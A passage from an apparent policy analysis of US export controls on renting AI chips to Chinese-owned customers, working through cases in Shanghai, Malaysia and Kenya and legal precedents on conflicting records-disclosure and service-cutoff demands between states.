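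Most conflicts are partial because the two states usually regulate different acts. China's Data Security Law restricts giving records to foreign authorities, but a company can still collect and keep those records. A blocking law forbids dropping a customer to obey a foreign measure, but a provider can still drop one that doesn't pay. A cloud company in Shanghai could ask new customers who owns them, file the answers and turn away those who refuse to reply. These steps would look like an ordinary credit check.

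Reporting is harder because the information reaches a foreign government and the provider can't take it back. The usual remedy is approval from the host state, but the report may harm that state's own companies. Cutting off a service is hard because it injures one identifiable company, which can prove its loss with a contract and has a strong motive to sue or complain to a ministry. A company that the provider turns away at the start loses less and often can't tell why it was refused.

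### Case A: licensed chips in a Chinese data center

Suppose 21Vianet wants to put 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips in a Shanghai data center. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, the exporter, perhaps Nvidia or a server maker, would apply to BIS. The H200's TPP of about 15,800 is below the policy's ceiling of 21,000, so BIS would review the application case by case. The chips would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the licence would have to permit large rentals as well.

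As the recipient of the chips, 21Vianet would run the customer checks. The exporter would send the Bureau of Industry and Security a description of those checks and a list of remote users. For a Shanghai data center, that list would include nearly every customer who will use the chips. The exporter may get the list from anyone with the necessary knowledge, but only 21Vianet signs contracts with all the users.

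The conflict over identifying customers is curable. 21Vianet already has its customers' names and business licences, but the exporter must also confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to the chips. Finding out whether a customer supplies the Chinese army could expose 21Vianet's staff to a charge of espionage. They could instead ask each customer to sign a declaration, which is safer but works only if customers answer honestly. Keeping the results on file in China creates no conflict.

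If Chinese officials apply the strictest reading of the Data Security Law, the results cannot legally leave China without approval. Sending them through the exporter wouldn't help much. A two-step report is easiest to defend when the first recipient wants the data for its own business, but here the exporter has express instructions under the US policy to pass the data on to BIS.

Beijing has a reason to approve this report, because the chips don't arrive without it. (It may still prefer that 21Vianet buy Chinese chips.) The duty is therefore curable, although a public cloud's customers change constantly, so a list of users soon goes out of date. 21Vianet could reserve the chips for, say, 20 customers who agree to the disclosure, and ask for one approval covering all of them.

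Reserving the chips for other users would also make it easier for 21Vianet to refuse a company on the US Entity List, since it would not have to give the list as its reason. But if MOFCOM issued a prohibition order against the licence conditions, even refusing this way would put 21Vianet in direct conflict with Chinese law.

Cutting off a customer is the worst case. Suppose the United States adds one of the 20 customers to the Entity List six months later. 21Vianet would have to take the H200s away from a Chinese company because of an American decision, and could offer only much weaker chips as replacements. The customer could sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law without waiting for an order. Once an order was in force, 21Vianet would break Chinese law if it withdrew the H200s and its US commitments if it let the customer keep using them.

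BIS plans to verify applicants' certifications using "any methods it deems appropriate". Those methods are limited in China, because American officials can't inspect a data center there without the Chinese government's permission. BIS could refuse the next licence, but that wouldn't remove the first 2,000 chips from Shanghai.

The policy also sets a condition on trained models that no customer check can satisfy. The exporter must verify that neither the cloud operator nor its users will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS authorises the transfer. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and it's hard to see how such a company could honestly promise to meet this condition for a model it meant to publish.

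### Case B: a Chinese customer in Malaysia

An American company owns a data center in Johor. Since June 2026 it has rented 1,000 H100s there to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai AI company. The American company also sells software in China, where it has an office, several hundred employees and customers who owe it money.

The rental totals about 15.8 million TPP (1,000 × 15,832), above the 12 million threshold, and the customer's ultimate parent is in China. The provider needs a BIS licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the rental.

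| Rental | Total TPP | Does the provider need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No, if this is the only covered customer |
| 700 H100s at each of two linked sites | 22.2 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 11.1 million per site | Probably not |

With 700 chips at each site, the provider is only slightly below the threshold. If BIS adds together the chips rented by all covered customers at a site, a second Chinese company renting 58 H100s would put the provider over it. Disconnecting the two linked sites might remove the need for a licence, but the customer could no longer train one large model across all 1,400 chips.

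Malaysian law probably does not conflict with any of the five duties. Malaysia's privacy law protects personal data, so the provider would need a lawful ground to send BIS individuals' names. It could still report the customer's company name, its parent company and the number of chips.

The Malaysian government also seems unlikely to order the provider to keep the customer. Its trade ministry has promised that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The customer might still sue for breach if its contract has no clause covering changes in US law, but that would be an ordinary commercial dispute.

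Someone who checked only Malaysia would therefore find no conflict. The risk is in China, where the provider has property to freeze, managers whom officials can question and income that a court can seize.

The provider can reduce this risk for the first three duties by not involving its Chinese office. It can ask the customer in Johor for ownership papers and store them in Malaysia. The ban on giving foreign authorities data stored in China would then not apply to the licence application. If an employee in Shanghai gathers the same papers and saves them on a local server, the ban probably applies. The identification duty therefore presents a curable conflict, the record-keeping duty presents no conflict, and the reporting duty presents none as long as the records never pass through China.

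For now, a BIS licence could resolve the conflict over refusing service or cutting it off, since BIS considers rentals case by case. BIS is stricter about sales. Under the January policy, it presumes that it will refuse to let a Chinese-owned company outside China buy such chips. The same subsidiary might therefore be allowed to rent chips that it would not be allowed to buy.

Without a licence, the provider could cut the rental to 700 chips. Replacing the other 300 at an extra $1 an hour each would cost the customer about $2.6 million a year, compared with $8.8 million for all 1,000. The smaller cut gives the customer less to sue for, and Chinese officials less reason to make an example of the provider.

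If the Justice Ministry announced that the November 2026 rule was improper, this cure would probably fail, because the provider would still be reducing the service to comply with the rule, whether it removed 300 chips or all of them. It would need a BIS licence or a Chinese exemption, and Decree 835 offers no exemption to a foreign head office. Reporting could also become a direct conflict, because applying for a licence arguably helps to carry out the rule.

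### Case C: a provider with no business in either country

A Kenyan company owns a data center in Nairobi with 4,000 H100s, which it bought in 2025. It has no staff, property or customers in the United States or China. It rents 1,000 of the chips to the Nairobi subsidiary of the same Shanghai company. Assume that Kenyan law neither forbids the provider from reporting the customer to BIS nor requires it to keep the service running.

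The US duties are the same as in Malaysia, because they apply wherever the chips go. In practice, all five are free of conflict. China could announce that the rule was improper and claim that the ban binds companies everywhere, which would create a direct legal conflict. But China would have nothing in Nairobi to freeze, and a travel ban wouldn't matter much to managers who never go to China.

The United States has nearly the same problem and can only threaten the company's future supply of American technology. Suppose each of the 1,000 rented chips earns a profit of 50 cents an hour. The Chinese customer is then worth about $4.4 million a year (1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $0.50). If the company plans to buy 10,000 more American chips at the same profit, losing its supply would cost it about $43.8 million a year. On those figures alone, it should drop the customer if it thinks keeping the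 customer creates more than a 10% chance of losing that supply.

If the company doesn't plan to grow, even a high chance of punishment may not change its behavior. If it later replaced its H100s with Huawei chips, it would have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, and China would gain the kind of leverage over its chip supply that Washington has now.

### Results for the three cases

The marks below describe the position in early December 2026, before any Chinese announcement or order against the US rules.

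| Duty | Case A: 21Vianet in China | Case B: American provider in Malaysia | Case C: Kenyan provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Curable, with declarations from customers | Curable, if staff in China take no part | Free |
| Keep records | Free | Free | Free |
| Report | Curable, but only with Chinese approval | Free, if the records stay out of China | Free |
| Refuse | Curable, by reserving the chips for a fixed group | Curable, with a BIS licence or a smaller rental | Free |
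| Cut off | Curable at best, by moving the customer to weaker chips | Curable, with a BIS licence or a smaller rental | Free |
| After a Chinese order or announcement | Refusing and cutting off become direct conflicts | Refusing and cutting off become direct conflicts; reporting may too | Conflict on paper, with little effect |
| Main US lever | Refusing the next chip licence | Fines and prosecution | Stopping the supply of chips |

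The Kenyan case has the fewest conflicts, but it isn't the easiest to enforce. The company could carry out every duty without trouble from Nairobi or Beijing, but it might decide not to. The American company in Malaysia faces real legal risk in China but would probably obey Washington, because US courts can reach nearly everything it owns.

### Reported rentals in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, provides a rough check on whether these cases are realistic. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

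Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion on paper. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to the Reuters report *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026). One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. The records don't identify the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

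The Straits Times' companion list, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), explains that the $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and that Reuters could not establish which deals went through. The total therefore doesn't measure sales, but the list is still useful for judging scale. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded one order for 2,362 H100 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 18,896 chips and about 299 million TPP, roughly 25 times the threshold. The 1,000 chips in the Malaysian example are therefore a small rental by local standards.

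The ownership chain also resembles the one in the example, with a Chinese parent, a subsidiary in Southeast Asia and chips in third countries. The main difference is that Megaspeed isn't American. ByteDance's contract with Azure more closely matches the case of an American provider that has a Chinese customer abroad and that also does business in China.

Singapore and Malaysia have both opened investigations under their own laws, which supports the assumption that a host state may not object to the US rule. Tang reported that Singapore was looking into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. But both governments were investigating where hardware went. It is less certain that they would help Washington against a Chinese company that only rented chips in Johor, because neither has cited a local law against doing so.

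The Megaspeed case also gives some evidence about the effect of cutting off a provider's supply, the only means of pressure the US has in the Kenyan case. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Yet the records that Reuters saw include a July order by Speedmatrix for $804 million of Nvidia's newest systems from Aivres, a Californian server maker. If Aivres delivered them, Nvidia's refusal to sell only led the customer to switch suppliers.

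On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms, including Speedmatrix and Apex, on the Entity List (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Alibaba said that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that it would fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

Within ten days of the listing, DayOne Data Centers, which owns data centers in the region, cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A listed company that owns its chips but rents its building can therefore lose access to the building. The Kenyan company owns both its chips and its building, so a listing would hurt it more slowly.

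There is no comparable reported case of a local Chinese operator running customer checks under a US licence. Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is above the January policy's ceiling. If the Shanghai chips arrived without a licence, nobody promised BIS that they would check who uses them.

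### What evasion looks like to the provider

In the Chinese case, the most likely evader is a company on the Entity List that rents through a front company. 21Vianet would see a valid business licence under an unfamiliar name. It might also see that another company pays the bills, or that the account's administrators use the listed company's e-mail addresses. 21Vianet can find these signs in its own account records without investigating anyone's links to the army. Under Chinese law, it could ask the customer for an explanation but would need approval to tell BIS what it found.

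In Malaysia, the Shanghai company could split its contract between two subsidiaries, each renting 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP. Each subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so on the narrowest reading of the rule neither crosses the threshold, although their parent controls 15.8 million TPP. Shared administrators or a shared bank account would suggest that the subsidiaries belong together. Heavy traffic between their machines would be stronger evidence, because it could mean that they are training one model. The provider can measure this traffic without reading its contents.

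A customer can also split a purchase over time. It might sign for 700 chips in March, pass the ownership check, and add 300 in June through an amendment that the sales team treats as routine. Megaspeed's records contain many such changes. Both of the largest Apex deposits were for amendments to an existing agreement, and a supplementary agreement added another 44,820 petaflops. Even if that figure counts 4-bit operations, the shortest in common use, it comes to about 179 million TPP, or 15 times the threshold. A provider would catch a split purchase by repeating the TPP calculation whenever a contract changes.

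The Kenyan provider might deal with a reseller instead, such as a new company in Dubai that rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to customers it won't name. An order far larger than the reseller's revenue or a deposit from a company that isn't party to the contract would be an obvious warning sign. The provider could require the reseller to name its customers and allow checks on them. The reseller may have good commercial reasons to protect its customer list, so the provider could offer to have an independent auditor check the customers.

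Megaspeed showed several signs that outsiders could have noticed. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 saw no activity there (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Its accounts for 2024 listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Its Singapore and Malaysian companies had about $300 million of cloud contracts with each other, so on paper the customer for some of its Malaysian chips may have been a sister company.

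The Reuters list includes an agreement with Apex covering 2,248 computing modules and, in a separate entry, the purchase of 2,248 H200 servers. Only someone who saw both the agreement and the purchase could have noticed the match. The matching numbers suggest that Megaspeed bought those servers for Apex, but they don't prove it.

All of these signs have innocent explanations. Many cloud companies are new, run their data centers with few staff and lease equipment between subsidiaries for tax reasons. A provider that refused every such customer would turn away many honest ones, but the signs do justify asking who will use the chips.

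## When one state demands records that another forbids

A government that wants to know who is using a cloud provider's chips will eventually ask the provider for its records. If the provider keeps them in China, it can reply that Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids it to release them without Beijing's approval. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can subpoena the records and ask a US court to enforce the subpoena. The judge must then decide whether to order the provider to break Chinese law.

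American judges have faced this conflict for decades, in cases about aircraft, banks and e-mail. They have usually ordered the company to hand over the records, but these orders don't always produce them. In the longest such dispute, over the working papers of auditors in China, American inspectors got full access only after the two governments made a deal.

### What a company can plead

The company has two main arguments. One is comity, the respect a court gives to another state's law and interests when deciding whether to enforce its own order. The other is foreign compulsion, meaning that another state forced the company to act as it did.

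Comity leaves the decision to the judge, who may find that the American interest is greater. Foreign compulsion can be a complete defence or only a reason for a lighter penalty. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential 2018 summary of US law, allows either if the company is likely to suffer severe sanctions abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

American buyers sued four Chinese exporters of vitamin C for fixing prices. Three settled, and a jury found against Hebei Welcome and its parent company. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021), the Second Circuit threw out the judgment on comity grounds by two votes to one. The majority found that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, so the companies could not obey both countries' laws, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims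 Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies*.

The court also explained how the two arguments differ. Many trial judges had required companies pleading comity to prove that the foreign state would punish them. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) points out that the Second Circuit rejected this requirement. For comity, a real conflict between the two laws is enough.

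### The Aérospatiale factors

A government's requirement is a weaker defense for withholding evidence than for fixing prices. The leading decision on evidence arose from a plane crash in Iowa in August 1980. The victims sued the two French state-owned companies that had built and sold the aircraft and asked for documents held in France. The companies replied that a French blocking law made it a crime to disclose business documents for use in foreign proceedings, except under a treaty. They wanted the victims to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which French authorities would collect the evidence.

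In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), the justices held that the treaty was optional. They also declined to make litigants try it first, because it could be slow, expensive and less certain to produce the evidence. Instead, a judge should look at the facts of each case and consider five factors:

- how important the records are to the case
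- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how much a refusal would harm important US interests, and how much disclosure would harm those of the state where the information is

Lower courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it has acted in good faith.

Four of the nine justices would have told courts to try the treaty first in most cases. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for them, predicted that judges would do the case-by-case weighing badly and would rarely use the unfamiliar treaty procedures.

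Foreign secrecy laws seldom excuse a company under this test, because they don't remove an American court's power to order disclosure. The Supreme Court said that the French law, read literally, would stop a US judge from ordering a French company to answer even simple questions. French companies that chose to sell in the United States would then have an advantage over American competitors, who must hand over their documents. Any government could also shield its companies from American lawsuits by passing such a law.

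A judge therefore treats a secrecy law mainly as evidence of how much the foreign state wants to protect a particular kind of information. The judge also considers how strictly the state enforces the law. In the Iowa case, the magistrate had noted that France did not seem to enforce its law strictly.

The Court also quoted the American Law Institute's view that laws blocking evidence deserve less deference than laws regulating conduct. That probably helps explain why a Chinese rule on prices protected the vitamin C exporter, while a Chinese rule on disclosure did not protect three banks.

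### Three Chinese banks refuse a subpoena

In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed the three banks for records about a defunct Chinese company. Investigators believed a North Korean state-owned firm had used the company as a front to obtain US dollars. The company had made more than $100 million in dollar payments between October 2012 and November 2015 through the Chinese banks' accounts at US banks, and investigators had found no sign of legitimate business.

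The court kept the banks' names secret. The South China Morning Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt* identified them from an earlier case as Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. A grand jury issued the first two subpoenas. The Attorney General issued the third under the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, because the bank that received it had no American branch.

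The banks said that Chinese law let them release the records only under a 2000 agreement on mutual legal assistance, in which each government promises to gather evidence for the other's criminal investigations. China's Justice Ministry wrote to the court promising to handle a request promptly, but the United States refused to make one. According to Judge Tatel's opinion in *In re Sealed Case* (2019), American officials had made 50 requests to China for bank records over ten years, and 35 had produced none. The officials considered most of the responses to the other 15 late or inadequate.

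In March 2019 Chief Judge Beryl Howell ordered the banks to comply. They didn't, and in April she held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day. Her opinion, *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, explained that minor fines "would hardly be felt" by banks worth billions of dollars, and warned that she might raise the amount. One bank argued that it had searched for the documents, preserved them and asked Beijing for permission to release them. Howell replied that preserving documents was the least a court expected. She suspended the fines while the banks appealed.

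The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld her order that July. The US government had conceded that the banks would break Chinese law by complying, so the outcome depended on the other factors. The right-hand column of the table gives an estimate of how the same factors would apply to an American provider if a grand jury suspected a Shenzhen company of secretly training a military model and demanded the customer file from the provider's Beijing office.

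| Factor | Which side it favoured in the banks' case | Which side it would probably favour in the cloud case |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the records | The US: they were the foundation of the investigation | The US |
| Specificity | The US: named accounts and fixed dates | The US, unless the demand covers all customers |
| Origin of the information | The banks: it came from China | The provider |
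| Other ways to get it | The US: earlier requests to China had mostly failed | The US |
| National interests | The US: North Korea's nuclear weapons outweighed bank secrecy | The US, if it has good evidence of military use |
| Hardship | The banks, very slightly | The provider, more strongly |
| Good faith | The banks | The provider, if it asked Beijing for approval |

National security was the most important factor. The banks relied on a 1987 decision in which the same appeals court had refused to penalise a state-owned bank for obeying foreign secrecy law. Tatel distinguished that case because it concerned ordinary law enforcement rather than national security, and because the bank's manager could testify about many of the facts. He conceded that the Chinese banks had the better argument in one respect, because the 1987 bank could have closed its branch in the country whose law caused the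 conflict, but "a Chinese bank cannot leave China", as Howell had put it. He called the decision on the Chinese banks "a hard call" and left it to Howell's judgment.

A court might now give more weight to hardship. Howell had found no case in which a Chinese state-owned company suffered severely for obeying a foreign court, and she doubted that Beijing would harshly punish banks it partly owned. An American provider lacks the protection of Chinese state ownership. China has since passed the Data Security Law, and in 2026 it issued its first orders against named foreign measures. A provider could therefore show a judge better evidence of hardship than the banks, but it would probably still lose if the government made a convincing national security case.

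An American fine of $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million a year. In 15 days it would exceed the largest Chinese fine for an unapproved disclosure. But losing a Chinese licence could cost a cloud operator far more, and the American fine must end when the grand jury is discharged. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank faced a more serious threat because it risked losing access to US dollars.

Earlier that year, the D.C. Circuit (2019) had upheld the same daily fine against a company owned by an unnamed foreign state. That company had also argued that the subpoena would make it break its own country's law.

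Congress went further in January 2021, letting US authorities subpoena any records of a foreign bank that has an account at an American bank, including records unrelated to that account. According to Clifford Chance's *Enhanced U.S. Subpoena Authority* (2021), a court may not cancel such a subpoena on the "sole basis" that it conflicts with foreign secrecy or privacy law. Cohen, Massey and colleagues concluded that the law places little or no restriction on prosecutors. The law covers only banks, so a cloud provider can still ask a court to treat a foreign secrecy law as decisive.

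### Microsoft's e-mails in Ireland

Microsoft fought its own case over records stored abroad and won for a time. In 2013 federal agents obtained a warrant for the e-mails of a customer they suspected of drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account information it stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the e-mails from its data center in Dublin. The trial court held it in contempt. In July 2016 the Second Circuit reversed, ruling that Congress had not intended such warrants to cover e-mails stored abroad.

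The Second Circuit based its decision on the meaning of an American statute, the Stored Communications Act, and not on comity with Ireland. Congress could therefore change the result by amending the statute, and it did so in the CLOUD Act of March 2018, less than a month after the Supreme Court heard the case. A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The government obtained a new warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) ended the dispute without deciding who was right.

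The CLOUD Act also created a comity procedure for challenging demands for the contents of communications. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 18, §2703*, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that would conflict with the law of a qualifying foreign government. The customer must be a foreigner living outside the United States. The judge considers both countries' interests, the likely penalties and whether there is a less harmful way to get the information. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

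A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement on data access in force with the United States. China has none, so a provider cannot use the procedure to invoke Chinese law. China probably won't get one soon, because the US Attorney General would have to certify that Chinese law strongly protects privacy and civil liberties. The CLOUD Act leaves ordinary comity available in other cases, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, so a provider with data in China can still rely on the Aérospatiale factors.

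The CLOUD Act would not help BIS much with Azure in China. It covers demands for communications and customer records in particular investigations, but does not require providers to report regularly on their customers. Microsoft could also argue that it does not control the records because 21Vianet holds them. A judge would probably want to see the contract between the two companies. If the contract entitles Microsoft to the customer list, Microsoft would have a hard time making that argument.

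If Microsoft has no such right, the government would have to pursue 21Vianet, and a US court would first need jurisdiction over it. Two of the Chinese banks had accepted the jurisdiction of US courts when they opened American branches, and the third had accounts at American banks. BIS could ask 21Vianet to consent to US jurisdiction before it received licensed chips. A US judge could then fine 21Vianet, but Chinese law would still forbid it to release the records without approval.

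### Ten years of dispute over audit papers

Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York. Their auditors must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, and let it inspect their working papers, which are the notes, bank confirmations and calculations behind an audit opinion. The Chinese government thought the papers might contain state secrets, and it did not let auditors send them abroad without approval.

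After accounting scandals at Chinese companies listed in the United States, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, tried to force the auditors to cooperate. In December 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO. The firms had refused to hand over papers on nine clients under SEC investigation, and said that Chinese law left them no choice. In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge rejected this defence and barred all but the BDO affiliate from auditing US-listed companies for six months. The firms appealed, so the ban did not take effect.

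The ban would have been hard to carry out. These four firms audited most of the large Chinese companies listed in New York and the Chinese subsidiaries of American ones, and no other firms could have replaced them quickly. In February 2015 the SEC settled with them. Each paid $500,000 and agreed to follow detailed procedures for four years when the SEC asked for papers. The firms would send the papers through the China Securities Regulatory Commission, China's counterpart to the SEC. If a firm failed to cooperate, the SEC could impose new penalties or reopen the case.

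The settlement kept the auditors in business, but Chinese officials still decided which papers reached the SEC. It also did not give the PCAOB the regular inspections that American law required.

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 to inventing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A few months later, in December, Congress put pressure on the auditors' clients by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting auditors fully. If the obstruction continued for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those auditors. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

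The PCAOB determined in December 2021 that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing inspections. Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations* reported that the SEC's chair praised the decision. Hundreds of Chinese companies then risked losing their American listings.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the American account, inspectors could choose any firm, audit or suspected violation to examine and share what they learned with the SEC. The Chinese account put more emphasis on Chinese officials' role. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* notes that these inconsistencies raised many questions, and that the PCAOB decided to run a test inspection before its next determination.

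### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB sent 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September 2022. It chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen, from mainland China, and PwC Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government, according to TMTPost. Inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and questioned the auditors directly.

In December the PCAOB announced that it had gained "complete access" and withdrew its 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*, it credited the leverage Congress had created with the delisting law.

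The test inspection covered eight audits. The PCAOB's reports, published in May 2023, found seven of them seriously deficient, including all four at KPMG Huazhen, because the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Most of the money came from the Chinese and Hong Kong branches of PwC, where staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

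In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the outgoing chair, Erica Williams, cited the case as an example of what access to Chinese auditors made possible.

By early 2026, American officials had begun to question the arrangement. In February SEC chair Paul Atkins told the Senate that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). He said they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, as Roland reported in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). They would do so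 with a 2026 budget 9.4% smaller than the year before, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The board was still publishing inspection reports, including one on KPMG Hong Kong dated 29 January 2026.

### Could BIS make a similar threat?

The SEC's 2012 case put pressure on auditors, who could not change Chinese law. The 2020 law threatened Chinese companies that wanted American investors, and Beijing could protect them by allowing inspections. If BIS fined Microsoft or 21Vianet for withholding customer records, the fine would have the same weakness as the 2012 case, because neither company can approve its own disclosure. To work like the 2020 law, a threat would have to put at risk something the Chinese government wants to keep.

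BIS has some leverage of this kind because it can refuse licences for chips such as the H200. But Congress threatened to take away New York listings that Chinese companies already had, whereas BIS already denies them the most advanced chips. To gain more leverage, BIS would first have to approve substantial sales and then make further deliveries depend on access to records. Chinese buyers could still turn to domestic or smuggled chips. BIS also cannot retrieve chips already running in Shanghai, whereas the SEC can stop trading in a company's shares at any time.

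BIS can make a more immediate threat over the computing power that Chinese AI companies rent outside China, because they depend on it and many of their providers will soon need licences. But BIS doesn't need Beijing's approval to see records that those providers keep outside China, so its threat is strongest where it least needs an agreement with China.

BIS has already used the threat of export restrictions to get China to cooperate with inspections. For years, Chinese officials had delayed visits to check that buyers were using American goods as promised. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to that buyer. After another 60 days, it could move the buyer to the Entity List. China then allowed more visits, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the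 Unverified List after successful checks.

Those visits are the closest precedent for inspecting a data center that uses licensed chips. An inspector can count H200s in an afternoon, but finding out who rents them takes much longer. It also exposes companies that never bought anything from the United States and may not know that BIS is interested in them.

### Would China have a reason to agree?

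The two governments shared some interests in the audit dispute. Both wanted to catch accounting fraud, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep raising money in New York. An inspection could embarrass an auditor, but it also kept the auditor's clients on the stock exchange.

China has less to gain from a general agreement on cloud records because it would help Washington enforce a rule aimed at Chinese companies. Chinese officials would also worry about what else the records reveal, such as which developers are preparing large training runs.

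China might accept a narrower agreement in exchange for chips it couldn't otherwise get. The agreement could cover only licensed chips in named data centers and let BIS choose which customer files to examine. Inspectors could read the files in Hong Kong with Chinese officials present, as the PCAOB did with audit papers. China might insist that they take away only a list of violations, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors could keep whatever information they needed. BIS could accept that limit if it mainly wanted to check for military users, but it would have trouble tracing a front company that used several providers.

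Only the two governments could make such an agreement. Ten years passed between the SEC's case against the auditors and the first full inspections. If talks over cloud records took that long, H200s installed today would be obsolete before American inspectors saw the list of their users.

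## When one state orders a service cut off and another orders it kept

Cutting off a service may stop the customer's work the same day, which leaves the provider little time to find a compromise, whereas a dispute over records can last for years while the records are kept on file. The closest precedents for AI chips concern a YouTube channel, office software, telephone lines and cloud storage.

| Service and customer | Who wanted the customer cut off | What stood in the way |
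|---|---|---|
| YouTube, for the Russian broadcaster Tsargrad | The United States and the EU | A Russian court order |
| Microsoft software, for the Indian refiner Nayara Energy | The EU | A suit in the Delhi High Court |
| German telephone lines, for the Iranian bank Bank Melli | The United States | The EU's blocking statute |
| Cloud services, for the Israeli government | Critics of Israel's conduct, including some of the providers' own employees | At Google and Amazon, reportedly, the contract |

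### A Russian court orders Google to restore an account

Konstantin Malofeev, a Russian businessman, is the majority owner of Tsargrad. The EU and the United States sanctioned him in 2014 over his role in eastern Ukraine, and Tsargrad opened its YouTube channel the same year. According to the English High Court's judgment in *Google LLC & Anor v NAO Tsargard Media & Ors* (2025), Google ended the service only in July 2020, more than five years later, after it had identified Malofeev as the owner. Compute providers have to trace their customers' owners in the same way.

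Google's contracts let it close an account to comply with the law and required disputes to be heard in courts in California or England. But in June 2020 Russia gave its own courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving Russians under foreign sanctions. Tsargrad sued in Moscow that August and won in April 2021.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), the Moscow court held that the sanctions contradicted Russian public order and could not apply on Russian territory. It also objected that Google had not given the 60 days' notice its own contract required, and had not explained which sanctions barred a free service to users outside Crimea.

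The court ordered Google to restore the account or pay a penalty of 100,000 roubles (about €1,000) a day, with the daily amount doubling every week. The total after *n* weeks would be 700,000 × (2^*n* − 1) roubles, which is 716 million after ten weeks and about 3 × 10^21 after a year, more than all the money in the world. An expert witness for Google told the English court that the typical penalty in Russian cases unrelated to sanctions was 1,000 roubles a day.

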